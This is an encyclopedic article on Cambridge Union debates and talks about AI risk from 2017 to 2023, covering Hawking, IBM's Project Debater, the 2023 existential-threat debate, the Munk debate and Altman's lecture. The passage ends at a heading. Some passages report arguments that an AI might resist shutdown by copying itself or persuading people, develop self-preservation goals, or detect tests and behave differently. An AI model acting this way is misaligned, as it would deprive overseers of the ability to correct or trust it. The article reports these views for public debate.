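# The Cambridge Union's recorded debates and talks on AI risk

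## The Union, its YouTube channel and its audience

The Cambridge Union Society (the Union) is a student-run debating society in Cambridge, England. It was founded in February 1815 and is the longest continuously running debating society. University officials shut it down in 1817, let it reopen in 1821 on condition that it avoided recent politics, and lifted nearly all their restrictions in 1830. The Union is a registered charity with its own building on Bridge Street, and is best known for its Thursday debates and visiting speakers. Its most famous event is probably the 1965 debate between the writer James Baldwin and the American conservative William F. Buckley, which the BBC filmed.

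Several of the Union's guests have spoken about artificial intelligence since 2017. Stephen Hawking lectured that year, an IBM machine took part in a debate in 2019, and in October 2023 the Union debated whether AI is an existential threat. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a lecture a few weeks later. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke in 2025, and in February 2026 the Union debated the use of AI in life-and-death decisions.

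A few terms come up often in these events. An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

The Union is sometimes confused with Cambridge's students' union, Cambridge SU, a separate body that represents students to the university. Cambridge SU lists the Union as the oldest and largest student society in the city. Students of Cambridge and of Anglia Ruskin, the city's other university, can take out life membership, and anyone else can buy an open membership, according to the Cambridge Union's *Gift a Membership* page. Life members can keep coming after they graduate. A member may bring a guest for £25, though the Cambridge Union's *our guest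 policy* rules out guests who could have joined themselves. The members elect students to lead the society, according to the Cambridge Union's *Who's Who* (2025). The Thursday audience is therefore presumably mostly students, with some graduates and townspeople.

### How a Thursday debate runs

The society's constitution (Cambridge Union, 2022) defines the "Main Debate" as the one held every Thursday night in Full Term, the weeks when the university teaches. Each debate has a motion, a sentence that usually begins "This House Believes". Three speakers argue for it (the proposition) and three against (the opposition).

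Most of the six speakers are invited guests, such as politicians, academics, campaigners and people from companies. But the Cambridge Union's *Michaelmas Term 2023* (2023), the printed programme or "termcard" for that autumn, invites every member to apply for a place among the six. Several of its debate pages have a blank portrait where a student speaker will go. Of 59 speeches that the Union posted from its autumn 2025 debates, most lasted ten to sixteen minutes.

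Audience members can interrupt a speech with a correction or question by standing up and saying "point of information", except during the first and last minutes. The speaker can accept the interruption or carry on. Those who want to speak for longer can raise a hand during the two rounds of floor speeches, and then speak for the motion, against it, or in favour of abstaining.

The Thursday debates are less formal than the competitive debating that the Union also teaches its members. In competitive debating, four teams of two get the motion fifteen minutes before they start, and each speaker has seven minutes. Guests at the Thursday debates know the subject well in advance and often work on it professionally.

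The evening ends with a division, in which audience members vote by choosing which door to leave the chamber through. The Cambridge Union's *Debating Guide Cheat Sheet* (2026), written for outsiders who want to stage their own debate, describes one door for the ayes and one for the nays. A full Union division has a third door for abstentions.

A recording is better evidence than a termcard of who spoke. The Cambridge Union's *Easter 2026 Termcard* (2026) warns that the programme may change, and guests do drop out.

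### What a division measures

A division records the opinion of the people in the room at the end of the night. The Union takes no vote at the start, so the result doesn't show how many people changed their minds, or in which direction. If 120 of 200 people agree with the motion when they arrive and 110 agree with it at the end, the proposition wins by 110 to 90 despite a net loss of ten supporters.

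The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, poll the audience before and after each debate. In a well-known 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI is an existential threat, against the researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. The blog post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, whose author admits to a strong bias towards Bengio and Tegmark, reports that 61% of the audience accepted the threat at the end and 39% dismissed it. A Union division would have recorded this as a comfortable win for Bengio and Tegmark. But the audience seemed to have moved towards the sceptics during the debate, which is why the author asks whether the two had lost.

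The existential threat debate took place on Thursday 12 October 2023, the last day of a period beginning on 3 October when the Union let any student attend its events without joining. This probably made the audience broader than usual, but the people there had still chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so the result can't be treated as a poll of Cambridge students.

The wording of a motion also makes the vote harder to interpret. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% could honestly vote either way, depending on whether they read "is an existential threat" as "might destroy us" or "will probably destroy us". Some people surely vote for the better speeches. Very little can be concluded from a narrow result, but a lopsided one still shows that a roomful of people who had just heard both cases came down heavily on one side.

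### The channel

In November 1947 the BBC carried one of the Union's debates live, the first university debate to be broadcast live on radio. The Union began its online archive in May 2011 on its own video site and later moved those recordings to YouTube. Its YouTube channel, @cambridgeunionsoc1815, dates from 19 May 2011, according to *Cambridge Union YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) by vidIQ, a company that sells analytics to video makers.

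Members can watch events live through a streaming service on the Union's website. Everyone else has to wait for the upload. The speeches from the debate of 12 October 2023, for example, went up on 22 October. The Union forbids its audience to film or take photographs in the chamber, so its own footage is in practice the main visual record of most of these events.

A lecture usually appears as one long video, sometimes with the questions split off. For a debate, the Union posts a separate video for each speaker. The Cambridge Union's *Connor Leahy* (2023), which shows the head of the alignment start-up Conjecture, is typical. Its title gives his name and the motion, and its description introduces him as first proposition speaker. Points of information stay in because they are made during the speeches. The floor speeches and the division seem to be left out, since none of the channel's 80 newest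 videos in January 2026 had a title suggesting that it showed either. Even a main speaker's video could be missing, as those 80 included only five of the six speeches from a debate on Tony Blair's legacy the previous November.

This matters for anyone who treats the channel as a record of a debate, because most online viewers, judging by the view counts, watch a single speech rather than the whole debate. A listing of the channel on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and AI models, dates from 16 January 2026 and gives views for 78 of those 80 videos. In a debate on immigration held on 30 October 2025, the first opposition speaker had 3,315 views and none of the other five had more than 745. Any given reply to that speech therefore had less than a quarter as many views as the speech itself.

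Something similar may have happened with Leahy. About half of the 21 comments under his speech praise it or agree with him, and only a couple disagree. One viewer, who had evidently gone on to the other videos, complained that none of the later speakers had answered Leahy's points. Many others may have heard only the case for alarm.

### How many people watch

The latest available totals for the channel are from 2 June 2025, when vidIQ recorded 175,000 subscribers and 24,751,519 views across about 1,490 videos. The Hugging Face listing from seven months later has 1,447 videos, which may be because it covers only the channel's main video tab. Around June 2025, vidIQ recorded 2.3 million subscribers and 353 million views for the Oxford Union's channel, roughly thirteen times the Cambridge channel's subscribers and fourteen times its views.

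Figures exist for only some of the AI videos. The table lists these figures with the date of each count, because counts from 2024 and 2026 are not strictly comparable.

| Event | Speaker or subject | Views | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Stephen Hawking, lecture | none found | |
| 2019 | Debate with an IBM machine | none found | |
| 12 October 2023 | Connor Leahy, existential threat debate | 12,477 | June 2024 |
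| 12 October 2023 | Rebecca Gorman, existential threat debate | none found | |
| November 2023 | Sam Altman, lecture | none found | |
| 28 October 2025 | Simon Clark, talk on science and "AI slop" | 562 | 16 January 2026 |
| Autumn 2025 | Jensen Huang, lecture | 63,985 | 16 January 2026 |
| February 2026 | Debate on AI in life-and-death decisions | none found | |

Leahy's number comes from a mirror site's copy of the Cambridge Union's *Connor Leahy* (2023) and is the most recent one found. Rebecca Gorman, the head of Aligned AI, spoke on the same side of the debate, but a similar copy of her speech, the Cambridge Union's *Rebecca Gorman* (2023), shows no count.

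Leahy's speech had 12,477 views, which is a lot for this channel. Among the 59 debate speeches from autumn 2025 in the Hugging Face listing, the median had 582 views, only eight had more than 1,000, and the most watched had 4,418. Leahy's speech had been online for about eight months and the others for three at most, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Huang's lecture had about ten times the views of the next most watched video among the 78 with a count, a conversation with the economist Richard Murphy (6,498), and nearly twenty times those of an appearance by the former US vice president Mike Pence (3,313). The subject of AI does not seem to explain this, because Clark, a science communicator with his own YouTube channel, also spoke about AI that autumn and drew an audience no larger than a typical debate speech gets. A reasonable guess, with so few videos to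 compare, is that people watched because Huang was famous and the business press was following his company closely.

It is harder to compare the Huang and Leahy videos with the most watched in the channel's history, because no list of those with view counts has turned up. For most of May 2025, the whole channel drew fewer than 10,000 views a day. Daily views then jumped to 93,141 on 26 May and passed 150,000 on each of the next two days. In eight days the channel gained about 861,000 views, close to nine tenths of its total for the month. vidIQ's data does not show which videos were responsible. But 27 and 28 May each brought in more than twice as many views as Huang's lecture had collected by mid-January, so AI is unlikely to be the channel's biggest draw.

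The Union also publishes a podcast, *In Conversation With... The Cambridge Union*. One directory lists 48 episodes, including Altman's lecture, which appeared on 18 November 2023. The episodes around it are named after individual guests rather than debate motions, so the podcast seems to carry only talks and interviews. The Union's Apple Podcasts page includes an event from February 2024. No download figures were found.

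### Other people's debates in the same building

The Union hires out its chamber and other rooms for conferences, company events and weddings. Some hirers have held debates on AI there, and the votes at those debates are easily mistaken for the Union's own.

On 4 June 2018, scholars on Chevening, the UK government's scholarship scheme for students from abroad, debated whether humanity should fear advances in AI. Chevening's *Artificial Intelligence* describes two teams of three, with five minutes for each speaker. The side in favour of fear pointed to deaths caused by self-driving cars, face recognition that failed on black women, and lost jobs. Their opponents replied that the supposed threats came from fiction, and that irrational fear should not hold up a technology that could improve lives. The chair polled the room at the start and found a majority for the motion. By the end a few people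 had switched sides, enough to reverse the result. A Union division would have recorded the final majority but not the change in opinion.

A second debate, on whether AI will destroy the human race, took place during the first Cambridge Tech Week, a local technology festival. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that a future AGI might wipe people out. Julian Huppert, who directs a forum at Jesus College, Cambridge, spoke on the other side, reading only text written by ChatGPT. In the college's *Could AI destroy humanity?*, Huppert recalls that the chatbot needed almost no briefing, wrote two speeches in seconds, including jokes, and could answer the other speakers once it had a summary of what they had said. Huppert's side won by 81 votes to 39.

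Huppert came away worried by how persuasive the machine had been. Its speeches may well have been good, but the vote doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Huppert mentions no vote before the debate, so the 81 may have included many people who already thought AI would not destroy them. A human speaker, Brian Mullins of the company Mind Foundry, was also arguing the same side.

The third event was the annual conference of CHIA, the university's centre for human-inspired AI, which booked the building for 22 June 2026 and advertised a "Cambridge Union-style debate" on whether AI is strengthening or eroding human judgement. No result of that debate has been found.

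## 2017 to 2019: Stephen Hawking's lecture and a debate with an IBM machine

Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, lectured at the Union on 21 November 2017 under the title "A Brief History of Mine". He was by then one of the most famous people to have warned that AI could end humanity, but he probably didn't repeat the warning in this lecture. Press reports describe a talk about his life, and none of them quotes a remark about AI.

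The fullest account, by International Business Times, draws on the local paper's report. Hawking joked about doing almost no work as an Oxford undergraduate and finishing on the borderline between a first and a second class degree. He told his examiners that he would go to Cambridge if they gave him a first and stay in Oxford if they gave him a second, and they gave him a first. He described learning at 21 that he had motor neurone disease, and seeing little point in a PhD he might not live to finish. Getting engaged lifted his spirits, and he began to work hard. Towards the end of the lecture, he looked forward to new experiments with supercomputers and gravitational waves.

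The article opens by recalling Hawking's predictions about AI and presents the lecture as a change from them, so the reporter would probably have included a remark about AI if Hawking had made one. He came closest to the subject of extinction when he said that humanity would not survive another thousand years without leaving Earth.

Even that comment was several years old. Hawking (2012) had made it in nearly the same words in *A brief history of mine*, a talk for his 70th birthday, where he also urged the audience to look up at the stars and not down at their feet. The Union students seem to have heard a new version of a life story he had told before.

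Hawking gave a later speech at Churchill College, Cambridge, on 12 December 2017. *In Words*, the Stephen Hawking Estate's list of speeches on his website, describes it as the last he made in public, though some accounts wrongly call the Union lecture his last public appearance. In *Sightsavers Speech*, Hawking (2017) talked mostly about his father's research on tropical diseases, retold the story of the Oxford examiners, and did not mention AI. He died in March 2018.

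### Where Hawking did warn about AI

Hawking's best-known warning dates from December 2014, when the BBC asked him about his new communication software, which used a simple form of AI to predict his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he answered that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He expected such a system to redesign itself at an ever faster rate, while slow biological evolution held people back.

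In October 2015 Hawking gave a different argument while answering questions from Reddit users. In the version the World Economic Forum published as *Stephen Hawking* (2015), he said the real risk was competence rather than malice. People who build a hydroelectric dam have nothing against ants, but they will still flood an anthill that is in the way. A superintelligent machine could do the same to people if its goals differed from theirs. This argument doesn't assume that the machine improves itself, only that it is very capable and has the wrong goals, and it is close to how alignment researchers describe the problem.

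Readers are most likely to confuse the Union lecture with the speech Hawking gave in Cambridge on 19 October 2016, at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* contains a transcript, which is more balanced than the BBC quotation. Hawking hoped that AI would help to end disease and poverty and repair some of the damage industry had done to nature. He also feared autonomous weapons, new ways for a few people to oppress the many, and an AI whose will conflicted with ours. He said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which.

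Hawking also gave the opening-night keynote at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 6 November 2017. Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017) quotes the organisers presenting his remarks as a starting point for discussion of AI and its regulation. He spoke at the Union two weeks later, so someone relying on memory could easily confuse the two talks.

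### The Hawking Fellowship

The Union and Hawking's family founded the Professor Stephen Hawking Fellowship in 2017, and Hawking was its first holder. According to the Cambridge Union's *The Hawking Fellowship*, the fellowship goes to a person or group with a significant impact on science, technology and its communication, especially for younger generations. Students, not the university, award it. The fellow gives an address in the Union's chamber during Michaelmas, the autumn term, to an audience that includes a scientific advisory panel and members of the Hawking family. The Phoenix Partnership, a British health software company, supports the award.

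| Year | Holder | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Stephen Hawking | Theoretical physics |
| 2018 | Jony Ive | Design at Apple |
| 2019 | Bill Gates | Co-founding Microsoft |
| 2020 | Jane Goodall | Study of chimpanzees |
| 2021 | Katalin Karikó | Research behind mRNA therapies |
| 2022 | Brian Cox | Particle physics and explaining science to the public |
| 2023 | The OpenAI team (lecture by Sam Altman) | ChatGPT |
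| 2024 | Jocelyn Bell Burnell | Discovery of radio pulsars |
| 2025 | Jensen Huang | Co-founding and running Nvidia |

Two of the last three awards went to people who build AI systems or the chips that run them. The fellowship rewards impact, so the awards don't mean that the students agreed with either company about the risks. But they gave the companies a platform where, unlike in a Thursday debate, no opposing speaker follows the lecture.

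### The 2019 debate and IBM's part in it

On Thursday 21 November 2019, exactly two years after Hawking's lecture, the Union debated the motion "This House Believes AI Will Bring More Harm Than Good". The Cambridge Union's termcard, *Michaelmas Term 2019* (2019), describes the event as run "in association with IBM Research". It lists Project Debater, an IBM system designed to debate with people, first among the participants.

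Project Debater had mostly faced human opponents one at a time. In San Francisco that February, it had drawn on 400 million articles to argue for subsidised preschools and narrowly lost the audience vote to Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. In Cambridge, it gave the opening speech for both sides, and two people on each team then continued the debate.

The human speakers for the motion were Sharmila Parmanand, a debate coach studying for a PhD in gender studies at Cambridge, and Neil Lawrence, the university's DeepMind professor of machine learning. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics at the University of Birmingham, spoke against it with Natarajan, who by then worked in economic risk analysis.

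IBM was promoting Speech by Crowd, an application that condenses large numbers of short opinions into a few organised arguments. In *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, written for *Fortune*, Kahn (2019) reported that the company would soon offer it to selected cloud customers. Noam Slonim, who led the project, suggested that businesses could use it to learn what customers thought of a product, and governments could use it to learn what citizens thought. Slonim also introduced the debate and answered the audience's questions about the machine.

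In the conference paper *Debating with Robots*, Gordon Mitchell, who studies argumentation at the University of Pittsburgh, compares the Cambridge debate with Project Debater's first public contests, in 2018. Those contests tested whether a machine could compete with a person. Mitchell argues that the Cambridge debate presented the machine as an aid to human thinking, which matched IBM's marketing. The format also suited the company because Project Debater was on both teams, so no vote could go against it.

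### How Project Debater made its speeches

Before the debate, people sent IBM more than 1,100 arguments through a website. Each could be only a few hundred characters long, with no links or footnotes, so contributors could give reasons but hardly any evidence.

The software first decided which side each argument supported. According to Kahn, it classed 570 as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, and discarded others as irrelevant. (A copy of the *Cambridge Independent*'s report, *AI Speaker debates itself at Cambridge Union* (2019), links the 511 to the speech for the motion instead, but Kahn's breakdown is more detailed.) The software also filtered out obscenities and racist language, which some people had submitted, apparently hoping the machine would repeat them in the chamber.

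Many of the remaining arguments made the same point in different words, so the software next found the duplicates and grouped related arguments. It also ranked the arguments by quality, using a model that IBM had trained on more than 30,000 statements that human reviewers had rated for persuasiveness. The model therefore gave higher scores to arguments that people find convincing, whether or not they are true.

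Finally, the software removed spelling and grammar mistakes, picked five main themes for each side and added a few supporting sentences to each. IBM said the whole process took about a minute, according to the Inquirer's *In a first, IBM's computer debater faces off against itself* (2019), an Associated Press report. Project Debater then delivered each four- or five-minute speech in a synthetic voice from a black pillar two metres tall.

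The audience laughed when Project Debater introduced technology as "an issue close to my artificial heart". Slonim explained afterwards that IBM's team had given the system a bank of humorous comments, and that it chose only when to use them. When someone in the audience objected that jokes about being a machine made the system seem conscious, Slonim replied that it was not.

People supplied both the arguments and the humour, so the two speeches are better evidence of what several hundred volunteers thought about AI in 2019 than of what a machine could reason out on its own.

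### The arguments

Mitchell counted five points in the speech for the motion: AI can't make moral decisions properly because it isn't human, biased training data will lead it to discriminate, and it will put people out of work, make them lazy, and help rogue actors do more harm.

Against the motion, Project Debater argued that AI would take over repetitive work and reduce human error, give people more free time, create jobs, and improve medicine and transport. Its fifth point was that AI would make life better in general, because the laws of humanity govern programmed machines. This point depends on AI systems doing what people want, which Hawking had doubted they would.

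The human speakers developed most of these points further. Parmanand warned of massive job displacement and doubted that a machine could replace the emotional closeness between a teacher and a class. Delacroix answered that AI's economic power would also create many new jobs. Natarajan acknowledged that the upheaval in the labour market was a realistic problem.

The speakers disagreed more sharply about bias. Responding to the claim that AI reduces human error, Parmanand said people tend to assume that anything mathematical is fair, which makes a biased system harder to deal with than a biased person. Natarajan replied that human decisions are also full of bias. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares AI with a perfect judge, but it doesn't really address Parmanand's point that people are less likely to notice or challenge bias when it comes from a machine.

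Parmanand argued more broadly that companies were developing AI in a world with existing hierarchies of power and weak regulation. Before the debate, she had given examples in Gates Cambridge's *Humans and robot to debate the future of AI* (2019), including flawed algorithms in criminal sentencing and surveillance to suppress political dissent. Delacroix thought fear of AI had gone too far, and compared it to earlier fears of electricity and cars, which can also kill. She accepted that people might manipulate AI, but thought it could be very beneficial if a wide range of people had a say in choosing its data. She said she didn't want to win on practical benefits alone, because the debate was about who people wanted to become.

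In his speech, Lawrence told the story of Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who could move only his left eye after a stroke and used it to dictate a book over several months. Compared with a computer, Lawrence said, everyone is in Bauby's position. He estimated that he was communicating with the audience at about 2,000 bits a minute, while Project Debater could manage around 60 billion, 30 million times as fast. He thought Delacroix's nickname for the machine, "Debbie", showed how readily people treat machines as human, and he proposed "Cybertronia the All-Knowing" as a more accurate name.

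He ended by arguing for caution, saying that people should believe AI will do harm because that is the best way to prevent it. This is a reason to act as if the motion were true, but it isn't evidence for the motion. Lawrence told Kahn that he personally thought AI could do "tremendous good". Union speakers are there to argue a side, so a recording of a speech isn't always a reliable guide to what the speaker believes.

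In these accounts, the speakers mostly discussed jobs, discrimination, surveillance and the manipulation of data, which were already familiar problems in 2019. None of their arguments concerned human extinction. Gates Cambridge described the motion as covering only "the next decade", and Lawrence also spoke of the next ten years. The motion on the termcard has no such limit, but a debate about one decade would naturally have left out the more distant dangers that worried Hawking.

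### The vote

The motion failed narrowly. IBM reported that 48.17% voted in favour and 51.22% against, with 0.61% abstaining. These percentages match a count of 79 to 84 with one abstention, or double or triple those numbers. Reported audience sizes range from 300 to about 500, so the margin was probably between five and fifteen votes.

Kahn reports a slightly different figure, 52.1% against the motion. Leaving out abstentions would raise IBM's figure only to 51.5%, so it doesn't explain the difference. On either count the vote was almost even, and a handful of people voting the other way could have changed the result.

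### How the press judged the machine

The same event produced opposite headlines. Global News ran an Associated Press report headlined *IBM's computer debater faces off against itself, comes out a winner*. KVIA, a local American station, republished a CNN report headlined *IBM computer struggles in Cambridge debate on the dangers of AI*. The first headline is true only in the sense that the machine spoke for both teams, so it was bound to be on the winning one.

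CNN judged that the machine had drawn the crowd but "didn't quite match up" to the human speakers. Its arguments were understandable and well organised, but some sentences were badly constructed. It also sometimes made assertions without arguing for them or drew conclusions that were wrong or too simple. Natarajan thought its case had less "empirical depth" than in San Francisco, though he credited it with bringing together a broad range of views. The short text box probably explains some of this, since it left contributors little room for facts.

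Slonim acknowledged that the machine had repeated itself once or twice, and had argued for AI with a point about bias that belonged on the other side. He told CNN there was still a "very significant gap" between what AI and people could do.

Local coverage was kinder and described an audience captivated by a "soothingly monotonous" voice. The other speakers used the machine's material in their own speeches. Mitchell counts 17 references to Project Debater, six of them to specific arguments it had made.

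CNN's verdict seems the fairer one, especially as the machine never had to answer an opponent, which is the hardest part of a debate. It gave only opening statements in Cambridge and still came off worse. Scientific American, reporting on a later study of Project Debater, notes that it scored very well on opening statements but was slightly worse than the human debaters overall, because it struggled to keep up a real exchange.

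Machines have since overtaken expert debaters, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions. The AI only tied with coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, which supports Lawrence's point about how much faster machines communicate. Most of the AI's effect had faded five to ten months later.

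## 2023: the debate on existential threat and Sam Altman's lecture

On Thursday 12 October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, the Union debated the motion "This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat". Human extinction had not come up in the Union's 2019 debate.

The Cambridge Union's termcard names five guests and leaves one place for a student. Recordings confirm the sides of only two guests, Leahy (2023) and Gorman (2023), who spoke first and second for the motion in videos both titled *This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat*. The termcard lists Joanna Bryson just before Gorman and above the opposition heading, so she was probably due to speak for the motion too. With three speakers to a team, that would leave Judy Wajcman, Indra Joshi and the student to argue against.

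| Speaker | Position in 2023 | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Head of the alignment start-up Conjecture | For |
| Rebecca Gorman | Head of Aligned AI | For |
| Joanna Bryson | Professor of ethics and technology, Hertie School, Berlin | Probably for |
| Judy Wajcman | Emeritus professor of sociology, London School of Economics | Probably against |
| Indra Joshi | Director of health, research and AI, Palantir | Probably against |
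| A student | | Probably against |

No recording of an opposition speech has been found, nor has the result of the vote. Joshi had earlier run AI work for England's National Health Service, and Wajcman had written about how technology speeds up people's lives, so they may have concentrated on present-day uses of AI, but this is a guess. The best evidence of what the proposition argued is viewers' comments on the two videos.

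### The case for the motion

One viewer summarised Gorman's speech in six points, the first being that AI doesn't always do what people intend. Gorman's example was social media, where systems meant to make the apps more entertaining had led to the deaths of teenagers. (Another viewer asked how, and Gorman presumably meant software that keeps recommending harmful material to vulnerable users.) Such systems had been in wide use for 20 years, and had helped some people and harmed others.

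Gorman then said that machine learning fails in edge cases, unusual situations that its training data hardly covers, and that people were using it for purposes it wasn't built for. If people let such a system decide when to fire nuclear missiles, one failure could be catastrophic. She proposed building AI that follows instructions, and then giving it good ones.

This argument holds only if somebody puts an unreliable system, not necessarily a superintelligent or malicious one, in charge of a decision on which millions of lives depend. An opponent could therefore accept everything Gorman said about machine learning and reply that governments should keep it away from the missiles, so the strength of her case depends on the reasons for thinking that they won't.

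A viewer called Antonio Vergine objected to the solution, arguing that an AI told to end world hunger might do it in a way that caused harm nobody had foreseen, because people can't know what it has understood about their values. Vergine compared this to chess, where a computer's move can look terrible to a person who can't see as far ahead. The comparison illustrates well why people can't easily supervise an AI whose plans are too clever for them to check. It is less useful as a point about values, because the chess computer's strange move still serves the goal its makers gave it.

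Leahy's speech is harder to reconstruct. He had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that promotes open-source AI, so he was warning about a technology he had helped to spread. One viewer called his opening "chilling" and said he had laid out a doomsday scenario. Another remembered him saying that AI was bound to move into legal work. A third, agreeing with him, argued that some life would survive climate change or a nuclear war, but that a machine intelligence might not care about the biosphere.

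The most sceptical question under Leahy's video was how an AI could stop someone from unplugging it. A common answer is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and that a very capable one might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. People might also have come to depend on it too heavily to want to switch it off.

### Escape or misuse: the debate in Toronto

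The Union's advertisement for the debate mentioned both autonomous weapons and "a malicious superintelligence". These dangers differ because people choose to build and use weapons, while a superintelligence might act against everyone's wishes, including its makers'. Perfect alignment would remove the second danger but do little about the first, because an aligned machine would still obey people who want to do harm.

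The Munk Debates had held a debate on the same subject in Toronto four months earlier, on 22 June. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, Tegmark began with the growing power of technology. Each step from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons has increased the damage that a single mistake or attack can do. He then described three ways superhuman AI could end in disaster. Its goals might differ from people's, the danger Hawking had illustrated with the anthill. Somebody might use an obedient AI to kill on a huge scale. Or people might give up control voluntarily,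 because companies, armies and governments that relied on AI would beat those that didn't.

The possibility of a voluntary surrender makes it hard to separate escape from misuse. Each company or army can make a sensible choice given what its rivals are doing, and people can end up unable to take the decisions back, even if no machine breaks out and nobody wants a catastrophe. This possibility also explains why a government might put an unreliable system in charge of its weapons, which Gorman's argument did not.

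Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so nothing in science rules out building an equally clever machine. Computers can also take in more data than people can and share what they learn with one another. He thought superhuman machines would probably arrive within a few years to a few decades. Someone might then use one to attack computer systems or manipulate people, or the machines might develop a goal of preserving themselves. Bengio counted a permanent loss of control over humanity's future as an existential catastrophe, even if people survived.

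LeCun agreed that such machines were possible but thought engineers could make them safe. He proposed AI that acts only to meet set objectives within safety limits, with something like empathy built in. Engineers would begin with a system about as clever as a mouse, check that it behaved safely, and only then build a cleverer one. He compared this to the decades of work that made jet engines reliable.

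Tegmark answered that learning from mistakes works for weaker technologies but not for one this powerful. His argument seems stronger. Jet engines became safe partly because engineers could study the ones that failed, and the failure of a superhuman AI might leave nobody able to study it. LeCun would have to reply that failures in mouse-level AI teach engineers enough to prevent later ones. That could be true, but the history of jet engines doesn't show it, because an engine can't detect a test and change its behavior, as an AI might.

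Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, attacked the idea that a machine could be cleverer than people at everything and still misunderstand a simple request. She argued that a superintelligent AI asked to fix climate change would know that people didn't want it to do so by killing everyone. This is a good reply to stories about machines that take their orders too literally, but it doesn't address a possibility raised by a commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a blog post by Karl von Wendt, that an AI might understand what people wanted and not care.

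On misuse, Mitchell said that terrorists could already find instructions for making weapons online, and that society's complexity makes it very hard for any group to kill everyone. She added that people often put technology to harmful uses, but that this doesn't make AI research itself an existential threat. The Toronto motion's focus on "research and development" helped her here. The Union's shorter motion would have made it harder to set aside what people do with AI.

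She also worried that talk of extinction could distract people from disinformation and job losses, and that restrictions on AI could hold back science, medicine and education.

The four speakers disagreed widely about how likely a catastrophe was. Tegmark put the chance above 10%, LeCun thought it was about as small as the chance of an asteroid wiping people out, and Mitchell thought it was negligible. Von Wendt's post originally gave Bengio's figure as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

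### What the two Toronto votes show

Before the debate, 67% of the Toronto audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, but 92% said the debate might change their minds.

The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. An early count of 61% to 39% suggested a swing of six points. The final tally was 64% to 36%, and Munk Debates declared the sceptics the winners on a swing of three points.

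A single vote at the end would have missed that swing, but even two polls don't show how many people changed their minds. The figures don't support the claim by Munk Debates (2023), made while publicising an article in the Canadian outlet The Hub, that only 3 percent of the audience did so. If 1,000 people voted both times, support fell from 670 to 640. That could have happened because 30 people switched and nobody else did, or because 130 people abandoned the motion while 100 others began to support it. One commenter on von Wendt's post thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but had moved towards Bengio anyway, because the sceptics' points were already familiar. If someone else moved the other way, the two changes would cancel out in the totals.

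The emailed vote is a more serious problem. Unlike the Union's vote by door, which counts everyone still there at the end, it counts only people who reply. Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many did, and a three-point change could easily have come from supporters of the motion being slightly less likely to answer. Von Wendt tried counting raised hands among the people visible behind the stage in the video and found nearly a tie.

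Von Wendt, who sided with Tegmark and Bengio, suspected that the sceptics had gained from disagreeing with each other, because Mitchell's dismissal of the whole danger made LeCun look moderate. He calls this speculation, and the swing was so small that it may not need explaining.

### Sam Altman's lecture

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the Hawking Fellowship lecture on 1 November 2023, nearly three weeks after the existential threat debate. The AI Safety Summit, an international meeting organised by the British government, began the same day. Altman came to Cambridge between appearances at the summit, according to Telegraph.ng's *ChatGPT boss says lack of AI skills risks locking older workers out*.

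Protesters interrupted the lecture by hanging signs above Altman saying that the technology "threatens democracy and humanity". Altman told the students that stopping AI development would be unfeasible, and that people shouldn't want to stop it because of AI's advantages. He was more hopeful about regulation. The summit had produced more agreement than he had expected on the need to develop AI safely, and he thought the world would eventually need a global regulator, which he compared to the bodies that oversee nuclear power.

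Altman's remarks about jobs made the headline. He said that younger workers were starting to outperform more experienced colleagues because they were more comfortable with AI tools, and that several heads of large technology companies had noticed this. He expected more young people to lead companies and invent things as a result. The student newspaper *The Tab* first reported the comments, and several people who attended the lecture confirmed them.

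Telegraph.ng supports the claim with a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 58% of people aged 16 to 24 had used ChatGPT, compared with 17% of those aged 45 to 54 and 5% of those over 55. The survey doesn't show that young people were better at their jobs. The only evidence for that was what a few executives had told Altman.

Altman described OpenAI's measures to make its models safe, which included testing, outside experts and systems for monitoring use. He said that safety was easy in theory, but that making a system both safe and useful to hundreds of millions of people was hard. Developers could learn to do this only "in contact with reality", he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*.

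This is close to LeCun's view that engineers make a technology safe by building it, and Tegmark's objection applies to it too. Releasing a chatbot to the public reveals faults that no laboratory test would find, and OpenAI can correct them while the harm is limited. The method works only if the harm stays limited as the models get more powerful. It also suits OpenAI commercially, because the company makes its money by releasing models.

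### The students' questions and "another breakthrough"

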